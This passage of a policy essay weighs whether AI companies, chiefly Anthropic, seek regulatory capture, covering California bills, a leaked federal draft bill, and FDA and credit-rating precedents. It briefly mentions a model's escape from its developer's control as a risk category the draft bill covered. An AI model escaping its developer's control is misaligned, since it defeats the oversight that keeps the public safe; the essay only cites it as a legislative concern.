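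Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority feared capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which is the kind of capture that R Street and many politicians have in mind. One of the three said regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run cost a billion dollars. Another said developers weren't seeking protection because they had yet to turn their products into a successful business. That is no longer a good reason to dismiss the worry.

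The study is dated, because its interviews took place before California, New York or Illinois had passed a frontier AI law and before the European rules applied. The interviews also record what observers believed about companies' motives, and those beliefs could easily be wrong.

The former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want a law that requires what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up.

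### Anthropic's record in California

Amodei said in KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that SB 53 would force companies to be open about how they measure and test for catastrophic risks, which was "something that Anthropic actually already does". The law therefore required little change from Anthropic. It probably gave Anthropic little advantage over its largest rivals either, because OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had also published safety frameworks.

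An endorsement like this is very weak evidence of motive. Suppose that 90 percent of sincere companies in Anthropic's position would have backed SB 53, as would 80 percent of purely self-interested ones. Someone who initially thought Anthropic was equally likely to be either should raise the probability that it is sincere from 50 to about 53 percent after learning of the endorsement. Positions that would disadvantage a company, or that concern issues where its interests conflict with the public's, are much better evidence.

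The earlier California bill, SB 1047, is harder to interpret. Amodei says he expected the governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto it unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral. He wrote several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsors and drafted most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that after legislators amended the bill, he told Newsom in August 2024 that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He also phoned Newsom, who vetoed the bill anyway.

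Lansing (2026), by contrast, writes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the far weaker SB 53. That account omits the August letter. But Amodei's account doesn't settle whether Anthropic wanted to weaken SB 1047 or save it, because it could have asked for the same amendments in either case.

California legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a State Assembly analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, excused false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. These changes helped the large developers, but the analysis doesn't say who asked for them, so it can't show that any particular company shaped the bill to suit itself.

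Other parts of SB 53 don't fit the theory that large companies wrote it to keep small ones out. Smaller developers are exempt from its main duties, and the law provided for a public computing cluster for start-ups and researchers. A press release from the California State Senate quotes Steve Newman, a co-founder of eight technology start-ups, calling the law "a reasonable and well-informed approach".

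### Companies that fought the rules

According to Amodei, every large AI company hated SB 1047, far more than they dislike legislation in general. Amodei competes with those companies and his account makes his own company look good, so it needs support from other sources. The experts in the 2024 study gave it a little support, reporting that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI and that the largest members may have the most control over what those associations say. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

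Some of the individual cases are more specific:

- OpenAI lobbied European officials not to classify its GPT models as "high risk", which would have brought strict legal duties.
- Mistral, the French developer, had as a co-founder Cédric O, a former high-level French official, who lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.
- Microsoft hired the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. It was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI.
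- Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates who shared its opposition to "misguided regulatory policy".

Anthropic also spends money on politics. Amodei says it has paid for efforts to counter Leading the Future, a political group that opposes AI regulation. He also says it has pushed in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts for laws stronger than SB 53, and that it played a key part in passing the Illinois law.

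Opposition to a rule can be just as self-interested as support for one. If Mistral had won an exemption that its competitors lacked, it would have gained an advantage from regulation without anyone raising a barrier to entry. A company that avoids a safety duty also saves the money it would have spent on compliance. Wei and colleagues doubt that some corporate complaints about regulatory capture are sincere, because capture is a convenient argument against any rule a company dislikes.

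### Anthropic's draft federal bill

The most revealing case so far is a bill that Anthropic wrote for Congress. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented a framework Anthropic had been promoting since June. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) includes a statement describing the proposals as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

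Safety advocates attacked the draft within hours, mostly for being weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied over the weekend. The next table summarises the dispute.

| Subject | Anthropic's draft | Main objection | Anthropic's reply in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | They register with the Commerce Department; developers may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the findings | With no licences or standards, evaluators can certify themselves | States should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators |
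| Halting a model | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | The procedure is too hard to use against an urgent danger | The power needs a guard against abuse, but the bar must not be so high that nobody uses it |
| Level of risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The threshold is too high | It comes from California law and probably needs another look |
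| State laws | Federal law replaces state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | States lose strong laws and get a weak federal one | The wording was "not precise enough", and Anthropic will revise it |
| Later changes | The Commerce Department can't set standards for evaluators or for safe models | Only Congress could strengthen the law | Later proposals may deal with some remaining problems |

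The threshold is the least distinctive part of the draft, though it has attracted the most public attention. Lansing found the figure of 50 people shocking, but California and the FRONTIER Act use it too. The draft was stricter about the kind of danger. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The government could not have used this power to stop a model likely to kill 40 people unless the model also threatened $1 billion in damage.

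The court procedure was more unusual. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), an evaluator who found an imminent risk would have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then have had to make a detailed case, separate from the evaluator's, to a federal court. The court would have decided every question "without deference" to the evaluator or the department, and would have had to consider how a halt would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill had made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm to the public if the model stayed in use.

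The draft also barred other agencies and officials from suspending a model, and barred state legislatures and courts from suspending one on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". His objection also applies to R Street's preferred alternative to regulation, in which private certifiers compete for customers. R Street expects a certifier that gives false assurances to lose credibility and money. That could work for faults that users quickly notice, but a lenient evaluator of weapons risks might go decades without an accident that exposes its leniency.

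Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on companies' security, on models that escape containment and on the risks of automating AI research. These provisions would have put real duties on Anthropic, which counts against the view that the company wrote the bill purely for its own convenience.

### Self-interest, or fear of the government

Anthropic had an understandable reason to want courts involved. President Trump has called it a "Radical Left AI company", and it had already lost a Pentagon contract in a dispute over military use. Hashim, who was very critical of Anthropic's draft bill, thought it was clearly written by a company that a capricious executive branch had targeted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, writes that the government had also forced Anthropic's Fable 5 model offline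 in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies.

Mowshowitz takes the danger of abuse seriously, but he draws the opposite conclusion from the Fable 5 case. He wants a formal procedure in which the government halts a model first and the company challenges the halt in court soon afterwards. Cimino had compared Anthropic's procedure to the law on urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that this law lets a court issue a temporary order without notifying the employer, which is close to what he wants. He added that a workplace accident is a limited harm, while a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. The government would also depend heavily on an evaluator the company had chosen, since it would have nobody else looking inside the company.

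So fear of the government can explain why the draft had a court procedure, but not why the procedure was so favourable to developers. It explains the draft's treatment of evaluators even less well, because a company worried about political interference might want to keep officials from choosing its evaluator but could still accept minimum standards for evaluators.

The draft also contradicted Anthropic's earlier statements. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that regulators should be able to update rules to keep up with the technology. In 2025, Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws partly because ten years was far too long given the pace of technical progress, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Yet under the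 draft, regulators could not have updated the standards, many state laws would have lapsed, and anyone who wanted stronger rules would have had to wait for Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, said that a law that displaces state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can "evolve in time".

### Amodei's reply

In December, Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about AI legislation, and that people should now judge the company by its actions. Amodei strongly disagreed. He said Anthropic would support five measures, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) lists in its Chinese translation of his post:

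1. Companies carry out internal risk assessments.
2. Advanced models undergo mandatory tests and audits.
3. Evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.
4. Waiting periods slow down *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.
5. Safety problems can delay or block further progress.

He added that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. This is almost the reverse of the leaked draft, which overrode the states and did little to control evaluators.

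Amodei took responsibility for two mistakes. He said Anthropic should not have made the text look like a complete bill, and that the clause on state laws was too broad. He described the text as an attempt to put the company's framework into legal language because some congressional offices had asked for it, and said it was not even a first draft of a bill. He had not read it himself because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

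That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's October statement that Congress should act on these policies. Amodei may well be telling the truth about what he read, but the congressional offices that received the text could not have known that Anthropic's chief executive hadn't looked at it. They might have used it as a starting point for a real bill. Mowshowitz argued that even if the draft was a compromise and not Anthropic's ideal law, sharing it showed legislators how little the company would settle for.

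The timing of the new position also has two explanations. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that recent progress had convinced him that companies must slow down. He published it in September, before the leak, so the leak didn't prompt his concern. But Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that his five legislative principles appeared on 30 November, after the backlash and after elections that will give Democrats control of both houses of Congress in January. By then, strict rules had become more likely whatever Anthropic wanted. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that his proposals had a chilly reception outside the company.

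Bullock's test is still the right one, and the next Congress will probably provide a chance to apply it. A bill with mandatory testing and the power to delay releases would be a real burden on Anthropic. Its lobbying on the details, especially in private, would be better evidence of its motives than another essay.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic publicly filed a prospectus for its share sale in the same month as the leak. In the passages Lansing quotes, the company warns investors that any safety controversy, "whether actual or perceived", could significantly damage the business. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* described safety as central to the company's brand. Klein and Leffler thought such a brand could keep a company honest, because the company has so much to lose. But if a perceived failure can do as much damage as a real one, the company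 also has good reason to spend money on appearances.

The prospectus says that the regulation Anthropic supports could raise its compliance costs and slow its growth relative to competitors. It also says that regulators have used the company's disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny than less transparent competitors face. If so, the simple story about Alder leaves out a disadvantage of openness. Alder's long risk reports might win it a hospital contract but also give an investigator a list of things to ask about.

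These statements carry some weight, since a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. But a prospectus lists risks because investors can sue if the company fails to mention one. A company has no similar reason to point out that a law might protect it from competition. The warnings are therefore good evidence that regulation could hurt Anthropic, but almost no evidence about whether it could help.

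### How a weak law could protect a strong brand

Critics said the leaked draft required too little of companies. That is evidence against one form of capture, in which large companies seek expensive rules to drive out small ones. But the draft could still reflect another form, because a weak law can protect a company by certifying it as safe and by preventing a stricter law that would expose unsafe practices.

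Suppose a state plans to test AI models for weapons risks, and that of two AI companies, Birch would pass and Alder would fail. Alder would have to spend $40 million fixing its models, and would lose a hospital chain's contract, worth $100 million in profit, to Birch. Congress then passes a law that overrides the state test and lets each company hire an evaluator of its choice. Both companies pass, at a cost of $1 million each. The hospital chain sees that both companies have equal certificates and picks Alder, the one it has heard of. Alder is $139 million better off than it would have been under the state test.

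The federal law has taken away Birch's best chance to prove that its models are safer, although it has not raised Birch's costs above Alder's. Alder would prefer this law to no law, because without it the state could go ahead with the test. Small start-ups might also welcome the weak law because it is cheap to obey. If so, they might never complain about costs, which is the usual warning sign of capture.

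This argument applies to Anthropic only if its reputation exceeds its practice by more than its rivals' reputations exceed theirs, and there is little evidence of that. A company whose models were the safest would want a demanding test, because xAI would get the same certificate from a lenient one. Anthropic's willingness to accept lenient evaluators is therefore slight evidence that it doubted it would do well on a demanding test, or distrusted the officials who would run it.

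The draft would also have given Anthropic less legal protection than Alder got. According to Cimino, the draft preserved state common law on liability, so people harmed by a model could still have sued its developer. If the developer's lawyers had shown the jury a favourable evaluation, the victims' lawyers could have asked who chose and paid the evaluator.

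## What does drug approval show about testing and reputation?

Drug companies also pay for the tests of their own products, yet a famous company's drug can still fail. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs through two systems. The first requires controlled trials, which are outcome-based tests because they measure what a drug does to patients. The second is a set of manufacturing rules meant to make every batch match the drug that passed. These are process rules, which inspectors enforce mostly by checking procedures and records.

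The trial requirement dates from 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas explain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that a 1938 law had already required the FDA to review a new drug's safety, but a drug received approval automatically unless the agency rejected it within 60 days. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Congress responded by requiring evidence that a drug works, giving the FDA power over tests on humans and ending automatic approval.

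### How a trial shuts out reputation

Suppose a company wants to show that its new heart drug prevents deaths. A good trial goes like this:

1. The company writes down in advance whom it will test, how many patients it needs and what it will measure, such as deaths within two years.
2. A computer assigns each patient at random to the drug or to a placebo, an identical pill with no active ingredient.
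3. Neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking which pill.
4. Staff who don't know either record the deaths.
5. Statisticians compare the two groups by the method the company wrote down at the start.

Random assignment stops the company from giving its drug to the healthier patients. Blinding deals with reputation more directly, because patients don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. Trusting a famous company may make them feel better, but patients in both groups trust it equally. If 30 percent of each group reports feeling better, the drug's measured benefit is zero.

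Fixing the measure in advance stops the company from searching for a favorable result. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 2.5 percent chance of looking beneficial on any one measure. If the company could check 20 independent measures and report the best, the chance would be about 40 percent. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials. If both are judged on a single measure fixed in advance, a useless drug would pass both about once in 1,600 attempts.

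Large companies often fail these tests. Grabowski and colleagues cite a survey of 15 large firms that did 80 percent of American drug research. Of the drugs they proposed to test on humans between 1963 and 1967, only 7.1 percent had won approval by April 1974. The companies probably dropped some for commercial reasons, but a good reputation clearly didn't get most drugs approved.

A trial of a few thousand people can still miss a rare harm. The company also has some influence over the result, because it chooses the dose, the patients and often the comparison treatment, but the regulator can see those choices in the trial plan and object to them.

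### What proof costs small firms

A test that ignores reputation can still entrench large firms if small ones can't afford it. After 1962, American companies introduced far fewer new drugs, and each one cost much more to develop.

| Period | New drugs introduced | Their share of prescription drug sales at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1961 | 233 | 20.0% |
| 1962–1966 | 93 | 8.6% |
| 1967–1971 | 76 | 5.5% |

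Grabowski and colleagues report one estimate that the development cost per drug rose from $1.2 million to $11.5 million between 1962 and 1972. The law was an obvious possible cause, but there were others. Researchers might have already made the easiest discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious even without a new law, and better science had made safety testing more expensive. The FDA at first suggested that the missing drugs were mostly unimportant. The economist Sam Peltzman found little support for that, since fewer than 10 percent of new drugs appeared to be ineffective either before or after 1962.

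Peltzman had estimated the law's effect by predicting how many drugs companies would have introduced without it, and attributing the whole shortfall to the law. His estimate therefore included any decline that occurred because easy discoveries were running out. Britain offered a better comparison, because its companies were similar and had access to the same science, but worked under a very different regulatory system. If research productivity fell by 60 percent in America and 40 percent in Britain, for example, only the additional fall in America could reasonably be attributed to American regulation.

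*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990) used British productivity trends in this way and grouped American firms by research spending. It found that FDA regulation caused "devastating reductions in research productivity" at the smaller firms. The largest firms had only moderate declines and apparently gained overall, because weaker competition raised their sales by more than the lost productivity cost them.

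This is stronger evidence of entrenchment than any yet available for AI laws. It also suggests that outcome-based tests can harm competition. But Thomas measured the advantage of being a large firm, not of having a good reputation.

### Why a neutral regulator may favour firms it knows

Such a result could arise because large firms had captured the FDA, but Carpenter (2004) showed mathematically, in *Protection without Capture*, that a regulator with no favourites could also treat large firms better. The regulator in his model wants to protect its reputation for keeping the public safe. A recall can't repair the damage from approving a dangerous drug, so the regulator has a reason to wait for more evidence. But patients want new drugs, so waiting has a downside too. The regulator approves a drug once further evidence is no longer worth the delay.

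It begins with an expectation based on the firm's earlier products. Call the expected harm *m* and the variance of that expectation, which reflects the regulator's uncertainty, *s*. After *t* years of review it has observed total harm *x*, with random noise of variance σ² a year. Its estimate of the drug's danger is then

(m/s + x/σ²) / (1/s + t/σ²)

and the variance of the estimate is 1/(1/s + t/σ²). The variance shrinks as evidence accumulates, but it starts lower for a firm the regulator knows well. When the variance is high, the regulator has more to learn by waiting, so it insists on a lower estimate of danger before it approves.

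Suppose the rule is simplified so that the regulator approves a drug once its estimated harm plus the variance falls to 7.2. Three firms submit drugs with identical evidence, which shows harm of 6 in every year of review, and σ² is 4.

| Firm | Expected harm at the start | Variance at the start | Estimated harm after a year | Variance after a year | Time to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer, assumed average | 6.0 | 4 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2 years 4 months |
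| Familiar, slightly worse record | 6.5 | 1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 1 year |
| Familiar, much worse record | 8.0 | 1 | 7.6 | 0.8 | 6 years |

After a year, the regulator thinks the second firm's drug is more dangerous than the newcomer's, but it approves the second firm's drug 16 months sooner because it is more certain how dangerous that drug is. Familiarity makes up for a bad record only up to a point. In this example, the regulator approves a familiar firm's drug before the newcomer's only if it initially expects the familiar firm's drug to have a harm below 6.9.

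Carpenter describes two other advantages of established firms. A long review hurts them less than it hurts a start-up with one product, because they can live off their other sales. The first drug for a disease also tends to get a faster review, and large firms are often first because they can afford to enter new markets early. If the first drug works for 60 percent of patients and they stop campaigning for new treatments, a second drug that works for 70 percent would help only 28 percent of the original group, because only 40 percent still need one. The regulator is then under less pressure to approve the second drug, even though it is better.

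In this model, a familiar firm can gain without an inflated reputation, even when the regulator correctly believes that its products are somewhat worse than average. If Alder dealt with an AI regulator every month, that familiarity might get it faster decisions than an unknown rival, and removing its lobbyists would not change that.

### What approval times show

Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, tested these ideas on 766 drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. Earlier academic studies had left out drugs that never won approval, which made the advantage of large firms look less than half as big. After 15 months, the FDA had approved over 40 percent of the drugs from firms in the highest sales category, but only 15 percent of those from small firms. The statistical models produced these estimates:

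| Comparison | Difference in expected review time |
|---|---|
| Annual sales of $5.8 billion, against $2.1 billion | About 2 months shorter |
| Largest firm, against smallest | About 2 years shorter |
| 30 submissions, against 1 | 15 to 18 months shorter |
| Foreign firm, against American | About 2 months shorter |
| Firm 51 years older | About 3 months longer |

When Carpenter and colleagues accounted for earlier submissions, the estimated effect of firm size fell by about 30 percent, and by up to 55 percent when they also accounted for mergers. American firms and old, well-connected ones did worse, although capture theory predicts that they would do best. Lobbying made no consistent difference once the models included submissions.

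The lobbying test is weak, though. The researchers had spending figures only from the late 1990s and applied them to drugs from as early as 1979. Companies may also influence the rules long before the FDA reviews a particular drug. Even on the most favourable estimate, familiarity explains only a little over half of the size advantage.

It is also hard to tell whether the FDA was learning about the firms or the firms were learning what the FDA wanted. A company filing its thirtieth application has probably learned how to write one. Carpenter and colleagues thought it more likely that the FDA was learning about the firms, partly because older firms did no better, but they did not consider the matter settled. If the firms were learning instead, the case would be closer to the worry about AI rules, because firms would be getting faster approval through their skill with documents.

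The main objection to the model, which Carpenter acknowledged, is that it takes submissions as given, when firms choose what to submit. If an experienced firm drops its weak drugs early, its remaining drugs may deserve faster approval. Carpenter and Ting let firms choose in a later model, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*. In that model, if firms test a product only for a short time before submitting it, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large firms and reject good ones from small firms. The pattern reverses when firms test for a long time.

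The most direct evidence about brand comes from *Arbiter of science* (2012), a study of 839 drug applications that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004. Firms with higher scientific status won approval faster, and their status in fields unrelated to the drug mattered more than their status in the relevant one. A strong record in cancer research is little evidence that a new asthma drug works, so firms' general reputation seems to have helped them. The effect was stronger after a major drug withdrawal elsewhere in the industry, when reviewers presumably felt most exposed to blame. Because the study covers only approved drugs, it shows that status sped up approval but not whether it got useless drugs approved, which would be a bigger advantage.

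The advantage of being first is less reliable. Carpenter and colleagues found that the tenth drug for a disease waited about two months longer than the first, but the difference disappeared when they controlled for broad categories of disease. Zucker (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, found that such an advantage can come from regulatory capture or from a regulator's response to patients. It may also come from the regulator's knowledge. In Francisco Polidoro's study of 291 drugs, described in UT News' *Old Drug Standards Delay New Drug Approvals*, more than half of the newer drugs took over 20 months to win approval when the FDA had a lot of information about older drugs for the same condition, compared with 20 percent when it had less.

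Medical devices show the opposite. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first device of its kind spent 34 percent (7.2 months) longer in review than those that followed. The first company had to wait while the regulator worked out how to judge its device, and its rivals then benefited. The first company to submit a new kind of AI system could easily have the same experience. *Regulating the Innovators*, a brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that loosening device rules benefited small and inexperienced firms and could even make devices safer.

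### When the records are false

The maker of a generic drug doesn't have to repeat the original trials. Instead it shows, usually in a few dozen volunteers, that the body absorbs the generic in much the same way as the brand-name drug. After that, patients depend heavily on the factory to make every batch properly, and the regulator relies heavily on the factory's own records.

Ranbaxy, once India's largest drug maker, was a major supplier of FDA-approved generics to the United States. In 2004 one of its managers, Dinesh Thakur, investigated its data at his boss's request and found that the company had falsified test results for many products. He took the evidence to the FDA in 2005, but the agency did not block imports of more than 30 drugs from two of Ranbaxy's Indian plants until September 2008.

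In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. It admitted to false reports about stability tests, which check whether a drug remains good on the shelf. Companies are supposed to run these tests months apart, but Ranbaxy had run some of them on the same day or within a few days. An inspector who read the reports would have seen a perfect schedule, but a laboratory could have bought the pills from a pharmacy and tested them without relying on the reports.

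Ranbaxy kept a legal head start over its competitors even after the FDA discovered that it had lied. In February 2009 the FDA announced that applications from one of the company's plants contained untrue statements. Yet in November 2011 the agency approved Ranbaxy's version of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug and one of the best-selling medicines in history. Because Ranbaxy had been the first to apply, years earlier, the law gave it 180 days before the FDA could approve later applicants' versions. Ranbaxy made the pills at a different plant, in New Jersey, so the approval may have been reasonable. The head start didn't protect the company permanently, and a rival, Sun Pharmaceutical, took it over in 2015.

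Unlike Ranbaxy, most companies don't commit fraud. In a 2025 study, *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, In Joon Noh, John Gray and colleagues looked for a wider problem. They identified where 2,443 generic drugs sold in the United States were made, and matched drugs from India and other emerging economies with American-made drugs that had the same active ingredient, dosage form and method of use. They counted reports to the FDA of severe adverse events, those involving hospitalisation, disability or death. The Indian-made drugs typically had 54 percent more of these reports than their American-made equivalents.

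All these drugs had FDA approval, and their makers had to meet the same manufacturing standards. The difference came mainly from older generics, whose prices competition had pushed down most, so companies may have been cutting costs in ways that inspectors missed. FDA inspectors usually arrived unannounced at American factories but gave foreign ones notice, which makes it easier to clean up records before an inspection.

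The study can't prove that the factories caused the harm, because doctors and patients report adverse events voluntarily and nobody randomly assigned patients to Indian or American pills. It also compares countries, not companies, so it doesn't show that the companies with the best reputations had the worst results. It does suggest that two products with the same approval can have quite different results, which a buyer who looked only at the approval would not discover.

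### When a trial measures the wrong thing

Controlled trials provide much weaker evidence when they measure a substitute for what patients care about. Companies often want to use substitutes because deaths and disability can take years to appear, while a blood test or scan can produce results in months. By law, the FDA can grant "accelerated approval" to a drug for a serious disease if it improves a substitute that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

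Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab won approval this way in June 2021. Biogen had stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed certain to fail. When it analysed more of the data, it found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 percent less than those on the placebo, while the other trial still showed no benefit. Ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers voted that the favourable trial was not enough evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved it anyway because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's.

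The trials were randomised and blinded, and the drug did remove amyloid. But whether removing amyloid would help patients was a matter of judgement, which a company can try to influence. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with Biogen, including on a joint briefing document for the advisers.

Approval did not give Biogen a lasting advantage. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, covered the drug almost exclusively for patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. Medicare was a powerful buyer that examined the evidence for itself, which a hospital chain that accepted any certified AI model would not do.

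A substitute measure can make a harmful drug look beneficial. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. A trial of two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, found that they increased deaths even though they suppressed irregular heartbeats. Of 755 patients who took them, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

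Follow-up trials don't always make up for a weak measure either. A 2024 study by Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. More than five years later, only 20 had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial, but the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval. It is evidently hard to demand the proof normally required for approval once a drug is already on the market.

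### From drugs to AI models

Like a good drug trial, an AI evaluation could give every company's model the same tasks, hide the companies' names from the graders, and fix the measure and passing score in advance. When xAI's coding model failed the company's own honesty limit, xAI said that the limit didn't apply to coding models. A drug company would not win approval by announcing after a failed trial that the trial's measure didn't apply to its drug.

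Carpenter's model probably applies to AI evaluation too. An evaluator that sees Alder's models every six months will become more certain about Alder, and may ask a newcomer for more evidence before giving the same verdict. Publishing how much evidence a company needs would limit this advantage. So would a deadline for the evaluator's decision, as long as an unfinished review did not count as a failure.

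The biggest difference between drugs and AI models is that a drug stays the same after approval. The FDA can treat a pill made in 2026 as the drug that passed a trial in 2016, as long as the factory makes it correctly. An AI company may change its model several times a year, and a little further training can alter how the model behaves or weaken its safeguards. In the study by Carpenter and colleagues, drugs that won approval had waited about 25 months on average. AI companies would replace most models before a review that long ended, so evaluators need tests they can repeat quickly on each new version.

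A drug trial also tests a drug for a defined use. Doctors can prescribe a heart drug for something else, but they know which patients and doses the trial covered. People use the same AI model to write school essays, run hospital software and look for security flaws. No trial can cover all of that, so whoever picks the tasks strongly influences who passes. An accurate certificate would name the version and uses that the evaluator tested, but Alder's sales staff would much prefer one that just said the company was safe.

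## What do credit ratings and bank rules show about official approval?

Bond investors have long relied on credit ratings, which reduce an agency's opinion of whether a borrower will repay to a few letters. AAA marks the safest debts, and BBB the weakest that still count as "investment grade". Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. For decades, US rules required banks, brokers and funds to use their ratings, and the rules stayed in place after the agencies made some very large mistakes. This is the closest precedent for the fourth premise, that an advantage survives even after the gap between brand and practice is known.

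### How ratings gained legal force

In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed its rule on how much capital brokers must have. When brokers calculate their capital, they have to deduct part of the value of each bond they own, in case its price falls. The new rule allowed a smaller deduction if a "nationally recognized" agency had rated the bond investment grade. Suppose the deduction is 5 percent for such a bond and 25 percent for any other. A broker with $10 million of bonds would then deduct $0.5 million if they all had that rating and $2.5 million if none did, whether or not the broker trusted the rating.

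The rule made reputation a legal qualification. According to the SEC's *Report on the Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003), it required national recognition to ensure that ratings were credible and that the market reasonably relied on them. So a new agency needed a reputation to win recognition, but would struggle to build one while its ratings had no legal use. Smith and Wright (2021) note in *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* that the SEC had recognised only ten of the about 150 rating agencies that existed before the 2008 financial crisis. The SEC didn't publish its criteria until a 2006 law required it to.

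Other regulators borrowed the idea. Money market funds, which many savers treat like bank accounts, could hold only highly rated debt or unrated debt of similar quality. Savings institutions could not own bonds rated below investment grade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation*. State laws, foreign regulations and private contracts also used recognised ratings.

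The SEC had good reason to want a stricter capital rule, since at least fifty brokers had failed between 1968 and 1970, putting customers' savings at risk. But its first draft, in 1972, did not mention ratings. Smith and Wright found in the archives that firms close to the New York Stock Exchange proposed using them. The exchange already had a similar rule for its members, so those firms were asking the SEC to require everyone to do what they were already supposed to do. Small brokers objected to the cost of the new rule, and one predicted it would "virtually force all small broker-dealers out of business". Some SEC staff privately doubted that the ratings were reliable and would have preferred to use market prices.

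### The regulatory licence

In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets* (1999), the law professor Partnoy argued that a rating agency can be wrong often and still sell ratings, because once rules depend on ratings, it also sells a *regulatory licence*, meaning the legal advantages that come with a good rating. Borrowers will pay for the licence even if the rating gives investors no information. This differs from the usual view, which follows Klein and Leffler's theory of a brand as a bond. On that view, an agency survives because investors trust it, and bad ratings would destroy that trust.

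He illustrated this with a company that certifies meat. At first, shoppers pay attention to its seal only if the meat is good. Then the government requires people to buy only meat with a Grade A seal from an approved certifier. The company can now give the seal to meat full of fat and filler, because shoppers need the seal anyway. It must keep the government's approval, but it can worry much less about what shoppers think. If there are only a few approved certifiers, it can also raise its price.

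According to Partnoy, the crash of 1929 had badly damaged the case for trusting ratings, yet in 1931 a federal bank regulator began using them to decide how banks should value their bonds. In 1936 it barred banks from buying speculative bonds, as defined in the rating manuals. The rule excluded more than 1,000 of about 2,000 publicly traded bond issues. Ratings became much more common over the next few years. Regulators added no major new rules based on ratings between 1940 and 1973, and Partnoy found that the importance of ratings grew little in that period. It grew rapidly afterwards.

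A smaller case shows how a fund could follow such a rule without serving its purpose. In January 1997 the lender Mercury Finance failed to repay $17 million of short-term debt. Moody's and S&P had rated Mercury's debt "second tier," and federal rules limited money market funds to 1 percent of their assets in second-tier debt. Three funds had about 5 percent of their assets in Mercury's debt, but they were within the rules because two smaller agencies had rated it first tier.

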